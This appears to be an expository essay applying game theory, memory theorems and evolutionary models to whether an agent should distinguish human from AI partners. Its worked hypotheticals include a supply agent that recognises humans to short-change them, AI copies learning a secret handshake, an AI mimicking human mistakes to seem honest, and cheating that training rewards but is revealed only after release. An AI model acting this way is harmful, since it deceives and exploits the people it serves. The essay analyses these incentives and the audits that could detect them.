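Against a partner known to be a person, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 can therefore pick the worse side at most 4% of the time.

Now take two histories that end in the same observation but favor opposite sides of the same bet, each by a margin of at least m. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets the same way after both, and it must do badly after at least one of them. Nayebi's memory theorem turns this into a bound. The agent's average regret over such pairs is at least

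q × 2m / (1 + 2m),

where q is the probability that a randomly drawn pair and bet present such a conflict and the agent's memory merges the two histories.

At the second meeting in the corridor, the robot sees a partner approaching, as it did at the first. The probability that the partner will now go right is 0.72 if it went right the first time and 0.23 if it went left. The smaller margin from 0.5 is 0.22. If the robot's memory always merges these two histories, its regret averages at least 0.31 over equal numbers of each history. The bound is tight, because a robot that always keeps left has exactly this regret. A robot with an average regret of 0.03 can merge the two histories in at most about 10% of such pairs.

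A corollary extends this to regimes, which are hidden conditions that determine which kinds of bets the agent faces. If two histories belong to different regimes and favor opposite sides of the same bet by a clear margin, low average regret again limits how often the agent's memory can merge them. If the regimes are partner types, an agent with low average regret must keep people and AI systems apart in memory wherever its evidence about them reverses the best bet. Nayebi requires each answer to be clearly right in some minimum share of cases, which excludes the constant policy that undermines the 1970 theorem.

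Relying on averages also weakens the conclusion when conflicts are rare. If only 1% of the pairs in the corridor involved a conflict, the lower bound on the regret from merging all of them would drop to about 0.003. An agent could then have very low average regret and still ignore a rare type of partner.

### How finely the agent must remember

At the second meeting, the corridor robot only needs to remember which side its partner passed on. An agent with more varied tasks needs to remember more, and Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem shows when it must store its full beliefs. In the theorem, an agent receives information, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which of many decisions it faces. If any two different beliefs about the hidden state would lead to different optimal actions in at least one of these decisions, then the smallest summary that still allows optimal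 decisions is equivalent to the agent's probabilities for the hidden state.

The confirmation example becomes such a task if the reward for confirming, c, varies between 2 and 10 from job to job, and the agent learns c only after seeing the evidence about its partner. It should act at once if the probability that the partner is an AI exceeds (c − 2)/8. Any two different probabilities lie on opposite sides of this threshold for some c, so the agent has to remember the probability itself. If c were always 7, it would need to remember only whether the probability is above 0.625.

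Nayebi finds the same contrast between simple and varied bets. Perfect play on bets at even stakes shows only which outcome the agent should consider more likely. But if each bet comes in K versions, where the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery whose known odds differ by version, an observer can estimate the event's probability from the agent's choices. The mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten versions and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

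*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) examines how much an agent must lose if its memory is too small. (A POMDP is a partly hidden environment in which an agent acts over time.) The loss depends on how much worse a wrong action is, how often the agent faces a situation where the choice matters, and how uncertain the right action remains given the agent's memory and current observation. If the current observation determines the right action, the agent needs no memory. For example, an agent that saw an "AI" tag on every message could treat the two types differently without remembering anything from earlier steps.

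Their general bound is uninformative for a single choice between two types, because it subtracts one bit from the remaining uncertainty, which is at most one bit in that case. Memory limits matter more when an agent must distinguish many cases. In one of their examples, an agent tracks an object that can be in any of K positions. With B bits of memory, it must be wrong in at least a fraction 1 − 2^B/K of the cases where only its memory can reveal the position. An agent with ten partners at once, each either human or AI, faces 1,024 possible combinations, so it may need ten bits of memory, compared with one bit for a single partner.

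### How far the theorems apply to humans and AI systems

These theorems require an agent to make only the distinctions that change its best action, so it doesn't need a category of "human". Yamin and colleagues call two domains control-equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. An agent loses nothing important by merging such domains. In the confirmation example, a person who always writes complete requests is control-equivalent to an AI system, so the agent has to remember something closer to "acting at once is safe with this sender" than to "this sender is an AI".

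Such a memory can still reveal who is human, because humans and AIs tend to write requests differently. If the agent also negotiates and schedules meetings with the same partners, it may need to remember several more differences between them. Together, these could identify most partners as human or AI, even though the agent has no use for the label. The distinguishing information can also be incidental. Yamin and colleagues compare memories when the agent reaches the bottleneck, which may come later in one domain than in the other. If it always came later with human partners, a step counter would be enough to tell them from AIs.

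An agent does not need to remember its partner's type if one action is close to optimal with both types. If confirming earned 9.8 instead of 7, an agent that always confirmed would lose nothing with people and only 0.2 with AI systems, so it would be within 0.3 of the optimum with both.

The theorems also require the agent to have evidence about the hidden type. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate the loss that no policy can avoid when the same history fits more than one hidden state. With two actions and two states of probability p₁ and p₂, where the wrong action loses Δ₁ in the first state and Δ₂ in the second, the unavoidable loss is the smaller of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂. In the confirmation example without any signal, this is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is also the value of knowing the type for certain. No agent can then come within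 0.3 of the informed optimum with both types, so Yamin and colleagues' theorem does not apply.

Weak evidence is not enough either. To stay within the 0.3 tolerance with both types, the agent must act at once on at least 90% of the AI systems' requests and at most 6% of the people's, which requires a signal that is about 94% accurate. But when half of the partners are of each type, a signal is worth using once its accuracy exceeds 62.5%. Between 62.5% and 94%, an agent gains by inferring its partner's type, but Yamin and colleagues' theorem, with this tolerance, does not prove that it must. Nayebi's approach suits this range better because it compares the agent with the best use of the same imperfect evidence.

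All of these results treat the partner as part of a fixed environment. A partner that learns during an episode can still fit this assumption if its behavior depends only on what the agent has observed, since Yamin and colleagues allow the observed state to include any history that matters. But a partner may respond to the agent's policy, for instance because it knows from earlier encounters how agents of this kind treat people. Changing the agent then changes the partner's behavior too, so an agent can lose reward by becoming able to tell its partners apart.

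## Games in which a player gains by not distinguishing partners

Good's proof that free information cannot hurt assumes that the expected reward r(a, t) of each action a against each partner type t stays the same when the agent gains access to a signal. But if partners know that the agent sees the signal, they may behave differently, which changes r(a, t). The agent can still act as it would have without the signal, but its expected reward may no longer be the same.

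Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. Suppose production is free and each unit sells for 12 minus the total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead chooses first and the other sees that choice before making its own, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best response is to make 3, and the price falls to 3. The only change is that the follower knows more, yet its earnings fall to 9 while the leader's rise to 18.

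The follower would like to promise to make 4 units whatever it sees. If the leader believed this, its best choice would again be 4, and both would earn 16. But once the leader has made 6 units, keeping the promise would earn the follower 8 instead of 9, so the leader has no reason to believe it. The follower is worse off because the leader knows it will look. If the follower could see the leader's output in secret, the leader would still make 4 units and the follower would lose nothing.

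Bertschinger and colleagues found that when the follower sees the leader's move through a noisy channel, slightly better information can raise or lower its payoff, depending on how noisy the channel already is. They also proved that in almost any game, some small change gives a player more information and a lower expected payoff. This theorem is weaker than it sounds because they measured information by a single number and allowed any change in what the signal reveals. Even a lone agent can lose that way, by giving up a useful clue for a larger amount of useless evidence. The follower's loss is more striking because the follower gains information without giving any up.

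### Humans who stay away

The agent that supplies goods can end up in the follower's position. It earns 3 for a full delivery, while a short one earns it 5 from a human and 1 from an AI system. If 60% of its partners are AI systems, it averages 3 by always delivering in full, which is its best option when it can't tell partners apart. If it can recognize humans and cheat only them, it averages 3.8.

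The figure of 3.8 holds only if humans keep buying. Suppose a human gains 2 from a full delivery, loses 2 from a short one and gets 0 by staying away. Humans cannot spot a shortfall in their own delivery, but if they know what kind of agent they are dealing with, they can work out what it will do. They then expect any agent that can recognize them to cheat, so they stay away. The agent earns 3 from each AI system and nothing from each human, so being able to tell its partners apart has reduced its average reward from 3 to 1.8.

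The ability to distinguish partners can be a disadvantage even if some humans keep buying. If a share x of the humans stops buying, the agent earns 3.8 − 2x, which is less than 3 once x exceeds 40%.

An agent gains from being unable to recognize humans only if they would otherwise know that it can, and only if they can refuse to deal with it. An agent that is the only supplier of something essential, or that a company has assigned to its staff, can cheat people without losing them. The agent must also have no other way to commit itself to honesty. A contract that fined it more than 2 for each short delivery to a human would make honesty its best policy even with partners it recognized. It would then earn 3 and, unlike an agent that can't recognize humans, could still use that ability where it helps, such as to confirm the details of people's requests.

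Blindness also reassures humans only if a blind agent would treat them honestly. If AI systems were 40% of potential partners and everyone bought, the best blind policy would be to cheat everyone. Humans who foresaw this would start to stay away. In one equilibrium, two-thirds of the humans buy, so that humans and AI systems are equally common among the agent's customers, and the agent delivers honestly half the time. It earns 2.4 per potential partner, which is less than 3 but twice the 1.2 it would earn if it could recognize humans, because then they would all stay away.

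### The envelope game

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models a partner who reacts to whether a player looks at what cooperating would require before agreeing. One example is asking a colleague to proofread a paper. People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once and suspicious of one who first asks how long it is. Both may agree this time, but the one who asks might refuse a longer paper.

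In each round of the game, the first player receives an envelope that contains the temptation to defect, which is low with probability p > 1/2 and high otherwise. The first player chooses whether to open the envelope and then whether to cooperate or defect. The second player sees both choices and either ends the game or continues it, in which case another round follows with probability w.

If the first player cooperates, it gets a and the second player gets b. If it defects, it gets c_L when the temptation is low and c_H when it is high, and the second player gets d. The payoffs satisfy c_H > c_L > a > 0 and b > 0 > d. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that

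pb + (1 − p)d < 0,

so the second player would rather have no relationship than one with a player who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Suppose a = b = 1, c_L = 2, c_H = 10, d = −20, p = 0.9 and w = 0.8. The first player's expected total payoff then depends on both players' strategies as follows.

| First player's strategy | Second player ends the game if the first looks | Second player ends the game if the first defects | Second player always ends the game |
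|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Look, and cooperate anyway | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 1.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Always defect | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

There is always an equilibrium in which the first player defects and the second ends the game. Cooperation without looking is also an equilibrium, with a second player who leaves if the first looks, provided that

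a / (1 − w) ≥ p c_L + (1 − p) c_H.

The left side is what the first player earns by cooperating for as long as the game lasts. The right side is the average temptation to defect. Only the average matters because a player who looks will lose the relationship anyway, so it might as well defect whatever the envelope contains.

If the second player objects only to defection, looking is free. The first player can then open every envelope and wait for a high temptation, so cooperation is an equilibrium only if

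a / (1 − w) ≥ c_H.

In the example, the relationship is worth 5, which is more than the average temptation of 2.8 but less than the high temptation of 10, so cooperation can last only if the first player does not look. Hoffman and colleagues expect people to cooperate without looking mainly in situations like this, where large temptations are rare and defection does serious harm.

According to Hoffman and colleagues, if there is even a small chance that the first player looks, the second player does better to leave when that happens, although it gains nothing directly from the first player's ignorance. In the example, the second player loses 1.1 on average if it leaves a selective cooperator as soon as that player looks, and 3.9 if it waits for a defection. Hoffman and colleagues also considered a larger set of strategies and found no further equilibria, as long as strategies do not randomize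 or depend on the round.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether players could arrive at the same behavior without reasoning about any of this. They simulated two populations, one for each role, in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. This rule is a standard model of evolution, and they note that it also describes reinforcement learning and some forms of imitation. They varied a over 50 values, started from 10,000 random mixes of strategies and recorded the populations after 1,000 generations.

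The populations settled into one of three patterns. In one, first players always defected and nearly all second players always ended the game. In another, first players cooperated without looking, while some second players left if the first player looked and others left only if the first player defected. In the third, all first players cooperated, some after looking and some without, and second players left only if the first player defected. Each pattern was stable under the same conditions as the matching equilibrium. Looking does not directly reduce a player's payoff in the model, unlike in evolutionary models where recognizing a type does, so it hurts the player only through how partners respond.

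With the numbers above, cooperating without looking is the better strategy for the first player if at least 37% of partners object to looking. It earns 5 from every partner, while selective cooperation earns 1.9 from partners who object to looking and 6.8 from those who object only to defection.

The envelope shows what a player would give up by cooperating, not who the partner is. Learning a partner's type is equivalent to opening the envelope if the type determines how much the agent would gain by defecting, and if whoever can end the relationship cares how the agent treats both types. Suppose a company uses the supply agent to serve its human staff and its AI systems, and finding out who sent an order reveals whether the agent would gain by cheating. If the company drops the agent for looking, the agent does best not to look as long as 3 / (1 − w) is at least 3.8, which means the chance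 of another order must be at least 21%. If the company can react only to short deliveries, the agent stays honest only if 3 / (1 − w) is at least 5, which means that chance must be at least 40%.

Between 21% and 40%, the agent serves honestly only if it doesn't know whom it is serving. The company has reason to insist that the agent not know if it loses more than one and a half times as much on a short delivery as it earns on a full one.

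The parallel fails if knowing a partner's identity helps the agent serve that partner better. An agent that confirms details with people but acts at once for AI systems gives neither group a reason to leave. Hoffman and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they say that people want politicians to consider how a decision could harm the public, but not how it could harm their own careers.

### Experiments on helping without checking the cost

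*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested these ideas with people. One participant decided whether to help someone at a personal cost, and another then decided how far to trust that participant with money. In the first experiment, potential helpers could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the second, Jordan and colleagues measured how long potential helpers took to decide.

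In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who helped without calculating were more trustworthy than those who calculated first, and observers saw them that way.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs. A potential helper had 10 pence, knew that helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence, and could check the exact cost, which was 5 pence. Helping gave 15 pence to a victim who had trusted another player with money and got nothing back. An observer could then send the helper up to 10 pence, which the experimenters tripled, and the helper decided what share to return. For half of the pairs, the observer could take into account whether the helper had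 checked the cost.

Engeler and Raihani again found that not checking signals trustworthiness, but their evidence that observers placed more trust in helpers who did not check was mixed. Not checking did not signal trustworthiness in people who paid to punish a cheat instead of helping the victim.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one central result from each of 26 published studies, including that of Jordan and colleagues. Their direct replication of the Jordan result used 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original, and found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. They caution that such a failure does not necessarily carry over to a paper's other results, or mean that the new estimate differs significantly from the old one.

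The envelope game depends on partners withdrawing from players who look, and these experiments provide only weak evidence that partners do this. Any conclusions about partner identity must also be inferred, because the hidden information was a cost and all the participants were human.

### Whether anyone can see the agent look

Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They argue that this is realistic for people, at least in some settings, because a person's reaction time or questions often reveal that they are gathering information. In the experiments, the researchers made looking visible by telling observers about it.

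Looking does not have to be visible every time. Suppose that in the numerical example the second player notices a look with probability v and then leaves. A first player who always looks, and cooperates only when the temptation is low, earns

1.9 / (1 − 0.72(1 − v)).

If v is more than about 0.14, this is less than the 5 the player earns by not looking. If v is zero, the player earns 6.8 by looking and has no reason to stay ignorant.

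For a trained network, v is probably close to zero. None of these studies involved AI, so this is an inference from how such networks work. A network can infer its partner's type from wording or past moves in the same computation that selects its action. It does not need to ask a question or take longer to respond, and its partner sees only the action. The partner can then react to being cheated but not to being recognized, so the network no longer has an incentive to avoid distinguishing partners.

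This is because partners who cannot detect whether an agent can recognize them will treat it the same way in either case. Then r(a, t) is also the same in both cases, and Good's proof applies again.

Humans may still suspect that some agents can recognize them. Suppose a share k of outwardly identical supply agents can. A human who buys from one at random expects a payoff of 2(1 − k) − 2k, so humans keep buying while k is below one half. In that case, the agents that recognize humans earn 3.8 and the blind ones earn 3. If k rises above one half, humans avoid all of these agents, and both kinds earn 1.8. Every agent would earn more if all were blind than if humans left, but no agent ever gains by being blind on its own.

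An agent learns to avoid looking only if looking lowers its reward during training. In the simulations by Hoffman and colleagues, second players always see whether the first player looked, and both players' strategies evolve together. If the supply agent instead trains with simulated humans who buy from it no matter what it can do, its training reward for recognizing and cheating them is 3.8. That reward drops to 1.8 only after release, when real customers find out.

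Someone other than the partner might be able to detect when the agent looks. In ForkWorld, a simple classifier could read the hidden domain from an agent's memory almost perfectly once the agent had evidence of it. An auditor with access to a network's internal state could test for partner type in the same way and publish the result. In the numerical example, detecting 14% of looks would be enough, so the audits would not need to be constant. But partners would have to believe the auditor and meet the same version of the agent that the auditor tested. The audit could also flag an agent that encodes its partner's type but treats all partners alike.

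### Differences that treatment creates

In the supply example, humans overlook short deliveries no matter how the agent treats them. Other differences between partners exist only because someone treats those partners differently. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how such a difference can arise between two groups that start out identical.

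In their model, employers assign workers to a basic job or a better one. Workers belong to one of two visible groups, B and W. Before meeting an employer, each worker decides whether to pay for training that qualifies them for the better job. The cost of training varies among workers, but its distribution is the same in both groups. Employers see a worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker is qualified.

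One of Coate and Loury's examples uses a test with three outcomes. Qualified workers pass it 40% of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 1 by giving the better job to a qualified worker and loses 3 by giving it to an unqualified one.

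If employers give a group the benefit of the doubt after unclear results, training raises a worker's chance of the better job from 20% to 100%. Everyone whose training costs less than 0.8 then trains, so 80% of the group is qualified. A worker with an unclear result is qualified with probability 0.92, so the employer is right to offer the job. If employers instead require a pass, training raises the chance only from 0% to 40%, and only 40% of the group trains. A worker with an unclear result is then qualified with probability 0.67, too low to risk a loss of 3. Employers can therefore treat W workers generously and B workers strictly, and their experience with each group will justify each policy.

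More generally, let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified, s(π) the test score they then require, and G(β(s)) the share of workers who find training worth its cost when the required score is s. A belief confirms itself if

π = G(β(s(π))).

If this equation has more than one solution, employers can hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both.

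Employers also lose by this. In the example, they earn 0.68 per worker from a group they treat generously and 0.16 from one they treat strictly. But a single employer who started treating B workers generously would earn only 0.04 from each, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. Each employer therefore does best to use the group label, although all would earn more if nobody had used it.

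Now suppose nobody can see the label, and 90% of workers are W. The average share of qualified workers is 76%. Employers need a share of at least 50% to give the benefit of the doubt, so they now give it to everyone. B workers then have as much reason to train as W workers, and their share of qualified workers rises to 80%. If employers could then see the label again, they would still treat everyone equally, because the label would no longer predict who is qualified. If fewer than a quarter of workers were W, however, the average would be below 50%. Employers would then treat everyone strictly, and the share of qualified W workers would fall to 40%.

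Coate and Loury point out that a regulator can enforce equal treatment of equal test results only if it sees everything the employer sees. They therefore study a rule that is easier to check, which requires employers to give both groups the better job at the same rate. This rule can reduce the number of qualified B workers. In the example, if more than about 81% of workers are W, the cheapest way to comply is to give the better job to many B workers who failed the test. Training then does less to improve a B worker's chance of getting the better job, and in the only stable outcome 20% of B workers are qualified, half as many as before the rule. Employers comply with the rule but still treat the same test result differently depending on the worker's group.

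Real people may be less prone to this. In the experiments reported in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome of such a rule, in which the stereotype disappears. They did not get the bad outcome that the theory predicts, because participants trained more than the theory implies.

Coate and Loury wrote about workers, so applying their model to human and AI partners is an inference. Suppose writing a complete request takes effort, and senders make that effort only if it gets them faster service. If an agent confirms every detail with humans regardless of how complete their requests are, they have no reason to write complete ones. Their requests stay incomplete, and the agent keeps finding that humans need checking. If the agent judged each request by its content alone, humans might take more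 care, and the difference between human and AI requests that made it useful to identify the sender would shrink.

Whether it would shrink enough depends on how much harder the task is for humans. The numbers from the job example illustrate this, with complete requests in place of training and immediate service in place of the better job. The effort of writing a complete request is again spread between 0 and 1 for AI systems, but between 0 and m for humans. If the agent gives everyone the benefit of the doubt, 80% of AI systems and a share 0.8/m of humans write complete requests. The agent still does best to treat humans generously if at least 50% of them write complete requests, which holds for any m up to 1.6. Equal treatment can therefore be stable even if the two types never behave exactly alike, as long as they behave similarly enough that the agent's best response to both is the same.

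If m is 2, only 40% of humans send complete requests when treated generously. An agent that can tell who is human then earns more by treating humans strictly, and the share who send complete requests drops to 20%. Equal treatment also cannot remove a difference that does not depend on treatment, such as a fixed format that a program uses for all its requests.

Measured differences between human and AI partners, including how people react to AI partners, may therefore partly reflect how agents have treated these partners so far. Coate and Loury note that an employer who understood how its workers respond to its standards would try different ones. A widely used agent could similarly learn how people respond to the way it treats them, but only if its training continued long enough for their habits to change.

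## Evolutionary models of recognizing a partner's type

In the simulations of the envelope game, strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, and no player reasons about what a partner would do. Biologists and economists have used the same approach to ask whether newcomers who recognize their partners' types can displace players who ignore those types.

The usual test is evolutionary stability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces to John Maynard Smith and George Price in the early 1970s. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, it earns more than any rare alternative. Players who introduce an alternative are called mutants, even when strategies spread because people copy whoever does well.

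The replicator equation is the standard model of how strategies spread. If a share x of the population plays a strategy that has payoff f, and the population's average payoff is f̄, then x grows at the rate x(f − f̄). The action probabilities of a reinforcement learning agent can follow the same equation exactly. This happens when the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^θ, where every action has its own θ, and training raises each θ at a rate equal to that action's payoff.

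Other training methods match the replicator equation less closely. Under the policy-gradient method from the confirmation example, the probability x of an action that beats its only alternative by Δ grows at the rate x²(1 − x)²Δ, compared with x(1 − x)Δ under the replicator equation. When the agent tries the better action once in a thousand choices, its probability therefore grows about a thousand times more slowly. The comparison with evolution also weakens when partners don't evolve. Human customers, for example, don't become more common because an agent treats them well. Huttegger and Zollman argue that even biological populations can be in evolutionarily important states that fail the stability test.

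### The secret handshake

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag earns 4 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise. In a population of hare hunters, a rare mutant that hunts stag nearly always hunts alone and earns almost nothing. Hunting stag earns more on average than hunting hare only if more than 75% of the population hunts stag. Hunting hare is therefore evolutionarily stable, although everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag.

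Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, found a way out of such traps. His mutant carries a signal that costs nothing, and it looks for the same signal in others. It hunts stag with partners who have the signal and hare with everyone else. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, each earns

3(1 − ε) + 4ε = 3 + ε,

while the hare hunters still earn 3. The mutants risk nothing, because they treat the rest of the population exactly as everyone did before.

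The mutants' advantage is tiny at first because they rarely meet each other. If each type reproduces in proportion to its payoff, the mutants take about 310 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, and only about 20 more to reach 99%. By then nearly everyone carries the signal, so a player that has the signal but hunts stag with everyone earns practically the same as one that reads its partner's signal first.

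So mutants that use the handshake can invade a population that ignores types if that population is stuck in a poor equilibrium. If everyone already hunts stag, mutants gain nothing by recognizing each other, because they can't get a payoff higher than 4.

The handshake can fail if sending the signal lowers a mutant's payoff even slightly. If it lowers the payoff by 0.05, mutants come out ahead only once they exceed 5% of the population. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) mentions two other obstacles from later work. The existing population may already use every available signal, leaving none for the mutants, or it may respond to unfamiliar signals in a way that hurts the sender.

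The handshake also fails to sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 3 each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a defector gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. Mutants who cooperate only with each other can take over a population of defectors. But a new mutant that gives the signal and defects then earns 5 from everyone it meets. Robson concluded that evolution can reach mutual cooperation in this game only temporarily.

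Copies of an AI model might also learn a handshake, and cooperate better with each other while treating humans as before. This is an inference from Robson's model, and it depends on how the copies learn. Suppose a designer trains two copies together in the stag hunt, using a method that adjusts each copy as if the other were fixed. Hunting stag after seeing the signal earns more than hunting hare only if the other copy already does so more than 75% of the time. If the copies start below that level, training pushes both back to hunting hare. A method that compares whole policies, each playing against its own copies, would favor the handshake immediately.

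### When it pays to check a partner

The economist Robert Frank asked how honest people could survive among cheats. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he argued that although a blush may give away a lie, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes Frank's model, in which honest and dishonest people differ in visible markers such as posture and facial expression. The markers vary from person to person, and honest people have to give up some of their payoff to recognize each other.

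The cost matters because a check is worth little when cheats are rare. A simplified example with invented numbers shows exactly how common cheats must be for checking to be worth its cost. Players meet at random and can start a joint venture. Honest players can pay 0.5 to learn their partner's type and refuse to work with a cheat. If they refuse, both players work alone and earn 2 each. The table gives each player's payoff after any cost of checking.

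| Player | Honest partner who doesn't check | Honest partner who checks | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, doesn't check | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Honest, checks | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheat | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Let m be the share of cheats. A check saves an honest player 2 whenever the partner is a cheat, so it is worth 2m on average. It pays if 2m exceeds 0.5, which means that m must be above 25%. More generally, if a check costs c and prevents a loss of L, it pays only if

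m > c/L.

When cheats make up less than 25% of the population, honest players do best not to check their partners. Cheats then earn 2 more than honest players, so they spread. Above 25%, honest players check and cheats earn only 2. Honest players earn more than that as long as cheats are below 75%, so the share of cheats falls. The population therefore settles at 25% cheats, with two-thirds of the honest players checking and everyone earning 3.

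This assumes that honest players can start or stop checking as conditions change. If checking were instead a fixed habit that spread by the replicator equation, the population would cycle around this point more and more widely until cheats took over.

Not checking a partner's type is thus the best policy only while cheats are rarer than the threshold, and in this model they don't stay that rare, because they do best when nobody checks. The policy can last only if something else keeps cheats rare, such as the law or a designer who screens partners. The same reasoning applies to human and AI partners if one type causes a loss that the agent could avoid by recognizing it, and if that type's numbers depend on how well it does.

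Koliofotis describes the common objection that Frank's model leaves out cheats who look honest. A mutant that had the honest marker but still cheated would spread and drive out cooperation, just as false signalers do in the handshake. Koliofotis replies that emotions cause both the marker and the honest behavior, so a mutant can't lose one and keep the other. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) accepts only part of Frank's thesis. It argues that emotions can act as commitments in assurance games, such as the stag hunt, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

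An AI system that imitates human spelling mistakes is like the honest-looking cheat, because its spelling has no necessary connection to its other behavior. Evidence from that other behavior is harder to fake.

### Deception that costs something

In Frank's model, players give up some of their payoff to identify others' types. In Heller and Mohlin's model, evolution determines both how well players recognize others' preferences and how well they hide their own. Each player has a utility function, which may differ from its actual payoffs, and a cognitive level n. Level 1 carries no payoff deduction, and the deduction grows with each higher level. Actual payoffs after this deduction determine which types spread.

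When two players meet, the one with the higher level may deceive the other. The deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The partner then chooses its best response to that belief. If there is no deception, the players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game those preferences define.

Two quantities determine whether an outcome is stable. The deviation gain, g, is the most a player can gain by switching to another action when everyone else sticks to theirs. The effective cost of deception is

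c = min k_n / q(n, 1) over all n ≥ 2,

where k_n is the cost of level n and q(n, 1) is the probability that a player at that level deceives one at level 1. It is the lowest price, per successful deception, at which a player can deceive the least sophisticated partners.

Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games only an efficient outcome, one with the highest possible total payoff, can be stable. In any other outcome, mutants who match the existing players but treat each other efficiently would spread, which is a version of the handshake. If players also have an action that holds any opponent below the efficient payoff, an efficient outcome in which everyone takes the same action is stable exactly when g is at most c.

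In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so g is 2. Suppose level 2 reduces a player's payoff by 0.5 and lets the player deceive level 1 players 20% of the time. Level 3 reduces it by 1.8 and raises the deception rate to 80%, and higher levels reduce it by at least 3. The ratio of payoff reduction to deception rate is 2.5 for level 2 and 2.25 for level 3, so c is 2.25. Cooperation is stable because c is greater than g. A level 3 mutant would earn 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 1.8 = 2.8, less than the 3 everyone else earns. If every reduction were half as large, c would be about 1.13, the same mutant would earn 3.7, and cooperation would no longer be stable.

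In the stable state, everyone has the lowest cognitive level and cooperates with everyone. They cooperate only because they would recognize and punish a mutant whose preferences led it to act differently. Tests of their behavior would show no discrimination between types unless the tests included a partner of a new type.

The result also depends on how well players recognize each other when nobody deceives them. Heller and Mohlin found that if players see their partners' preferences with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable state, however much fitness players give up to be able to deceive. They conjecture that populations in these games instead cycle between naive cooperation and periods in which players of several cognitive levels coexist and cooperation fails.

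In Heller and Mohlin's main model, players care about actions but not directly about who their partner is. An extension allows preferences that depend on the partner's type, as in earlier work by Herold and Kuzmics, who found that preferences that ignore type, including plain selfishness, are typically not evolutionarily stable on their own. Heller and Mohlin also find that stability requires some preferences that discriminate by type. This is evidence that indifference to a partner's type is unlikely to last. However, discrimination does not guarantee a good outcome, because nearly any outcome, including inefficient ones, can be stable in the extended model if deceiving others carries a large enough fitness penalty.

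In rock-paper-scissors, competition to outwit opponents can leave every player worse off. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1 but lets them always deceive level 1 players. One stable population has 10% of players at level 1 and 90% at level 2, and every player averages −0.9. If all had stayed at level 1, they would have averaged zero.

### Inference that protects cooperation

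The ability to infer a partner's disposition can also protect cooperators from exploitation. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated a player they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus each partner's payoff, weighted by the probability that the partner has the same values:

U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j B_ij.

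R_i is the reciprocator's own payoff, R_j is partner j's payoff, and B_ij is the probability the reciprocator assigns to partner j also being a reciprocator. If it can give up 1 to give a partner 3, it does so when 3B_ij exceeds 1, which means B_ij must be above one-third. B_ij starts at 0.5, so the reciprocator begins by cooperating.

The agent then updates its beliefs about its partner by Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers three types of partner, with a prior of 0.5 for reciprocators and 0.25 each for selfish players and unconditional altruists. It also expects players to act against their intentions 5% of the time. If the partner's first action is to keep its money, the probability that the partner is a reciprocator drops to 0.09, and cooperation stops. If the partner gives, the probability rises to about 0.66.

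The reciprocator must also consider what its partner believes about it. A partner who refuses to help may be selfish, or a reciprocator who has concluded that the first player is selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have each pair reason from what both players have observed, which avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

A rough calculation that ignores errors shows why this can raise an agent's payoff. Suppose two players meet for T rounds, and in each round each can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Two reciprocators earn 2T each. A reciprocator who meets a selfish player loses 1 in the first round and then stops giving, while the selfish player gains 3. In a population of only these two types, reciprocators earn more than selfish players once their share exceeds 1/(2T − 2), which is 25% for three rounds and about 6% for nine. An unconditional altruist would do as well as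 a reciprocator with cooperative partners, but would lose 1 to a selfish player in every round.

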